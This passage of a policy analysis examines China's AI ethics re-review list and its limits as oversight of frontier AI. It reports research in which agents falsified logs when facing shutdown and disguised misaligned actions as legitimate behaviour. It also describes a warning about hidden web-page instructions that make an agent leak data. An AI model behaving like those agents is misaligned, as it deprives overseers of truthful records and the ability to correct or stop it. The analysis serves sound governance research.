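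The guideline neither mentions expert re-review nor grades systems by their level of autonomy. It states that humans bear final responsibility, which seems inconsistent with how the driving guideline treats Level 5 cars.

Surgical robots are easier to classify. A robot arm that copies the surgeon's hand movements is not highly autonomous, but one that plans and makes its own incisions is on the list under either reading.

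The case for exemption is stronger for medical products than for cars. Manufacturers must register medical devices, and Chinese regulations require ethics review for clinical trials of them. The imaging guideline also applies ethical norms to every step from algorithm development to product registration. But a trial committee mainly judges whether it is acceptable to test a finished device on patients. A company can't safely assume that a later trial review will cover the years spent developing the algorithm, especially if the device may never reach a trial.

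### Power grids

On the narrow reading, the list probably excludes software that suggests settings to a human dispatcher and breakers that trip at a fixed current. A controller that reroutes power or cuts off whole districts on its own is a much stronger candidate. A blackout can stop hospital equipment and traffic lights, so the controller puts safety at risk even if 安全 means only physical safety. If 安全 includes security, the need to protect the grid against attack would be enough to include the controller. On the broad reading, the advisory software could also qualify if dispatchers have only seconds to respond and nearly always accept its suggestions.

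Article 26 lists no regulatory regime for energy, so the developer would have to show that some other approval includes ethics as a condition. Ordinary reliability or cybersecurity checks would probably not be enough.

Requirements for human control might have the side effect of exempting a system from expert re-review, because they make it less autonomous. A working group of TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has discussed a standard on how AI agents process data. In critical infrastructure, it would require two people to verify an action where necessary, according to SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). An AI agent running a power grid would be safer under this rule, but its developer might no longer need review by an outside ethics panel.

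### AI agents

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that can pursue a task over many steps, for example by running code, using a browser and sending messages. Chinese policy describes agents in much the same words as the entry. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three central bodies, including CAC and MIIT, issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism published with a translation, defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Under this definition, every agent makes decisions autonomously, so the only open questions are whether it is "highly" autonomous and whether it is used where safety or health is at risk.

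TC260 released a 90-page technical report on agents at its standards week in spring 2026. According to Concordia AI's summary, the report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats with measures against each. Most of the concerns are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about losing control. The report also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, including one for classifying agent applications by security.

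None of this binds developers. The preface to a companion report, TC260's *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), describes the series as research to inform future standards. However, SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) added a mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agent applications to the national plan. According to SESEC, the standard would require human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown, and would apply to agents that can use system or local tools. Its scope would therefore depend largely on an agent's capabilities. Some of those consulted objected that the definition of an agent was still unclear and that binding rules might come too early.

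The narrow reading of the ethics entry covers only systems built for a risky scenario. It would exclude a general assistant but include an agent built to test hospital networks for weaknesses, if that agent works with little supervision. The broad reading treats access to a computer and the internet as a security risk in itself, so it covers nearly every capable agent. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the third condition would exclude almost nothing if any connected computer counted as a risky scenario.

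The narrow reading leaves a gap, because an office assistant could act maliciously or falsify logs as easily as a hospital system could. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Concordia AI reports that eight of the models showed misaligned behaviour more than 65% of the time, and that some agents falsified logs when faced with possible shutdown.

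Agents do not have their own product approval like the one for cars. But the provider of a public agent service, like a public chatbot provider, could use its generative AI filing to claim the exemption. The planned security standard alone would not qualify a provider for the exemption, because a duty to meet a standard is not an approval with ethics as a condition.

### Base models with no stated use

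The entry is hardest to apply to a base model trained for no particular use. It lists only systems, whereas the public-opinion entry also lists models and applications. A base model that produces text when prompted may not be a decision system until somebody connects it to tools, and it has no stated scenario. On the narrow reading, such a model is clearly off the list, however capable it is.

The broad reading would count uses that the developer can foresee, such as medical advice or control of machinery. This stretches the term 面向, which means the developer is building the system for the scenario. The broad reading would be more persuasive if the developer had trained the model on thousands of simulated surgeries, or had already agreed to supply it to a power company.

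The base model on its own would not normally be subject to product approval. Re-review is more likely to come later, when another company adapts the model to set drug doses without a doctor's approval. That company would have to apply for re-review because it is developing a system for a health scenario. Its panel could ask how the base model behaves, but the training would already be over, and the people who did it might work for a different firm.

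## Whether the list amounts to oversight of frontier AI

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The severe risks that people discuss in connection with them are misuse, for instance to make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and loss of control by the developers. On a hopeful reading, the re-review list already lets the Chinese government oversee such models while companies are developing them. That reading needs four premises:

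1. the entries cover frontier models;
2. review comes before development;
3. the panel can recognise a dangerous project and stop it;
4. the authorities enforce the rules.

In November 2023, Concordia AI wrote that ethics review might become an important tool for AI safety. It noted that reviews during research and development are unusual in Chinese regulation, but thought the system's significance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it. In a longer report the month before, it had judged that China was not using its governance tools against frontier risks but could do so later.

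That is still a fair judgement of the re-review list. The rules require review before development, but the entries cover frontier models more or less by accident, and there is little public evidence that panels are reviewing any AI projects.

### Which frontier models the entries cover

The public-opinion entry is the strongest basis for saying that the list covers frontier AI, since a cautious ethics committee might well decide that a large language model falls under it. The autonomous-decision entry also covers highly autonomous agents built for risky settings.

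Neither entry depends much on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Suppose one company develops a new ranking model for short videos, and another trains a model that can carry out an entire cyberattack but plans to sell it as an office assistant. The video company's project is on the list, though a filing may exempt it from re-review. The other company can argue that its model isn't meant for a risky setting and that an office assistant does not mobilise people. If its ethics committee agrees, the more dangerous model gets no outside ethics review.

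SESEC describes the list as a procedural trigger for extra review, not a formal risk classification like the one in the EU's AI Act. So a model's absence from the list doesn't mean officials have judged it low-risk. The developer of a listed model has to go through a second review but doesn't have to meet any extra technical standard.

The list also leaves out most of what a rule written for frontier AI would need:

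| Possible element of a frontier AI rule | On the re-review list? | Closest provision in the 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for the computing power used in training | No | None |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | Applicants describe their own testing methods |
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | No | Reviewers weigh risks against benefits in general |
| Loss of control | Not by name; one entry covers high autonomy in risky settings | Questions about controllability in Article 15 |

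A computing threshold would suit advance review, because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A threshold like that would also give a company's ethics committee less discretion to classify the company's project as ordinary.

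A laboratory that used AI to create a new species of the kind listed in the 2023 annex would need re-review, but the company that developed the AI would not. This gap is odd because official guidance already connects AI, biology and research ethics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers new ethical risks in biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to obtain, and that it discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version.

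A defender of the hopeful reading can reply that officials always meant the list to change. MIIT and MOST could add a frontier AI entry without a new law, and they would find support among their own advisers. In autumn 2023, Chinese and Western scientists meeting at Ditchley Park in England called on governments to register models above a capability threshold and require outside audits. Around the same time, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, both members of MOST's expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote an article urging governments to register frontier models and evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. That committee had issued the 2021 ethical norms, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) regards as the first hint that concerns about frontier safety were entering Chinese policy debate.

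Officials have since become more explicit. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, by September 2026 China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and the standards committee TC260 had produced version 3.0 of the framework.

Ignorance of the risks probably doesn't explain why the list omits them, but priorities might. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Officials have put these concerns into guidance documents, but they didn't add a fourth AI entry to cover them when they reissued the list's AI entries in spring 2026, though they could easily have done so.

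### Whether review comes early enough

A listed project can't lawfully start until it has passed both reviews, even if the company never intends to release the result. This is an advantage over CAC's examination of generative AI, which takes place around the public launch. By then, employees may have been using the model for months, and somebody may have stolen it.

Review before development may be too early for a frontier model, though, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The follow-up reviews every six months might catch what the first review missed.

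The six-month follow-up is a good safeguard in principle, but an AI model can change a lot in that time. If a project passes the initial review and the expert re-review on 1 March, the first follow-up isn't due until 1 September. Suppose the model finishes training in June and turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. The company could use or release it before the committee looks again. Article 17 of the 2026 AI Measures requires the head of the project to identify changes in ethical risk and report them promptly, but the head may never learn about the new ability if nobody tests for it.

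The Measures also don't specify how much work counts as one activity. A company might apply separately for each training run, or once for a programme that produces several generations of models. Under Articles 19 and 20, as few as two committee members can clear a minor change to an approved plan if it doesn't worsen the balance of risk and benefit. An improved training method could look like a minor change in the paperwork but produce a much more capable model.

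After approval, oversight depends heavily on what the developer notices and chooses to report. Zhang Linghan, the head of an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, described Chinese regulation of frontier AI in similar terms in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter that cites the interview, China doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the government relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and report to it in good time. Zhang was talking about frontier regulation in general, not about re-review, but the description fits Article 17 well.

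### What a panel could recognise and stop

A panel's disapproval works in practice as a veto. Geopolitechs calls the procedure "quasi-administrative" approval and compares the continuing supervision to that of medicines. The comparison fits the follow-up reviews, but it fits the decision itself less well, because a drug regulator studies trial results, while the panel only judges whether the committee's assessment was compliant and reasonable.

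Recognising a dangerous project is harder. The most relevant criteria are those on controllability in Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures, under which reviewers consider:

- whether the model or system is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference;
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation;
- whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

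These are sensible questions about a warehouse robot. The company can test the robot in bad light, demonstrate the stop button and hand over its emergency plan. Losing control of a frontier model is a different problem, because the model might work around attempts to restrain it, or hide what it is doing so that nobody realises it should be stopped.

Chinese researchers have already seen signs of this problem in tests. Researchers working with a computer scientist at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena, a system that creates simulated tasks for evaluating AI agents. According to Concordia AI's summary, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. A panel that watched a demonstration could therefore be reassured by a capable model that was hiding its misaligned actions. Article 15 also covers whether a project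 keeps adequate logs, but logs are less reliable as evidence now that researchers have caught agents falsifying them.

Article 15 also covers whether a project's risks are in reasonable proportion to its benefits. A determined panel could use this to ask the developers how much a model would help a novice trying to make a dangerous virus. But the panel would be asking on its own initiative, and a panel in another province might not think to ask.

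China has institutions that could help with the testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a lower priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

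These tests show that Chinese evaluators can find at least some of the relevant dangers, but re-review doesn't systematically use their work. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July. It has published most of its reported results without naming the models. The 2026 AI Measures don't require a panel to obtain any such results.

That could change if CAICT sets up an ethics review service centre, which it has said it would explore. If an authority assigned the centre a re-review, experienced model testers might advise on whether a company should train its next model. They could test the company's previous model, since the new one wouldn't exist yet, and the results would be much better evidence than a written plan.

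### Evidence of enforcement

The 2023 Review Measures have been in force for three years, but most of the evidence on AI concerns preparations. MIIT launched its pilot programme in May 2026 in the provinces that contain national pilot zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026) lists the provinces' tasks as writing more detailed rules, helping organisations set up ethics committees, trying out service centres, carrying out reviews and turning the experience into technical standards. MIIT also plans a national network to monitor ethical risks, along with training materials and regular classes.

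Xinhua's report gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the programme. Neither example suggests that MIIT designed the programme with catastrophic misuse or loss of control in mind.

On 26 August, MIIT announced at a government press conference that it was organising AI ethics review and services in several cities. 新京报's news report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) doesn't give the number of cities involved or projects reviewed. MIIT also planned to monitor AI security risks and support research on value alignment (methods for making AI act in line with human values), but it did not present these plans as part of ethics review.

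Much now depends on the standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute are planning. These are meant to cover risk assessment, review procedures, ethics committees, service centres and the technical skills reviewers need. Concordia AI concluded in spring 2026 that such details would determine the impact of the 2026 AI Measures. For frontier AI, the standard on risk assessment could matter most, because it could recommend dangerous-capability tests, which the Measures don't mention.

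China's August 2026 guideline on AI in medical imaging includes priorities for ethics reviewers and calls for suitable levels of sensitivity and specificity (how reliably an algorithm detects disease and rules it out). It also calls for repeat tests on different equipment, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients, according to 科技日报's *从原则倡导到精细指导* (2026). So Chinese ethics bodies are willing to specify technical tests in a field that they know well. But they are proceeding one field at a time. They covered driving and medical imaging before intelligent robots, the subject of a guideline that Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reported on 1 December, and a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any of these fields.

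A search of Chinese news found no published case of an expert re-review of an AI project, and official accounts of the pilot programme don't mention any refusals or penalties. This is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because the 2026 AI Measures require organisations to register listed projects on a government platform but don't require anyone to publish the outcome. The pilot programme is meant to improve how review results are circulated (审查情况通报机制), although this may only mean among officials. If panels have turned down AI projects in private, other developers have had little chance to learn from those decisions.

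The authorities have acted more visibly on AI companions, under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Those rules have their own penalties. The University of Cologne's *regulation of ai* blog describes fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. Regulators can also suspend a service. According to the blog, the rules visibly affected China's largest AI platforms the day they came into force.

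The authorities also moved quickly when the AI agent OpenClaw attracted wide attention in early 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security issued its own guidance a week later. In both cases, however, people were already using the products. Re-review would require officials to act on a model the public has never seen, and there is no public example so far of them doing this.
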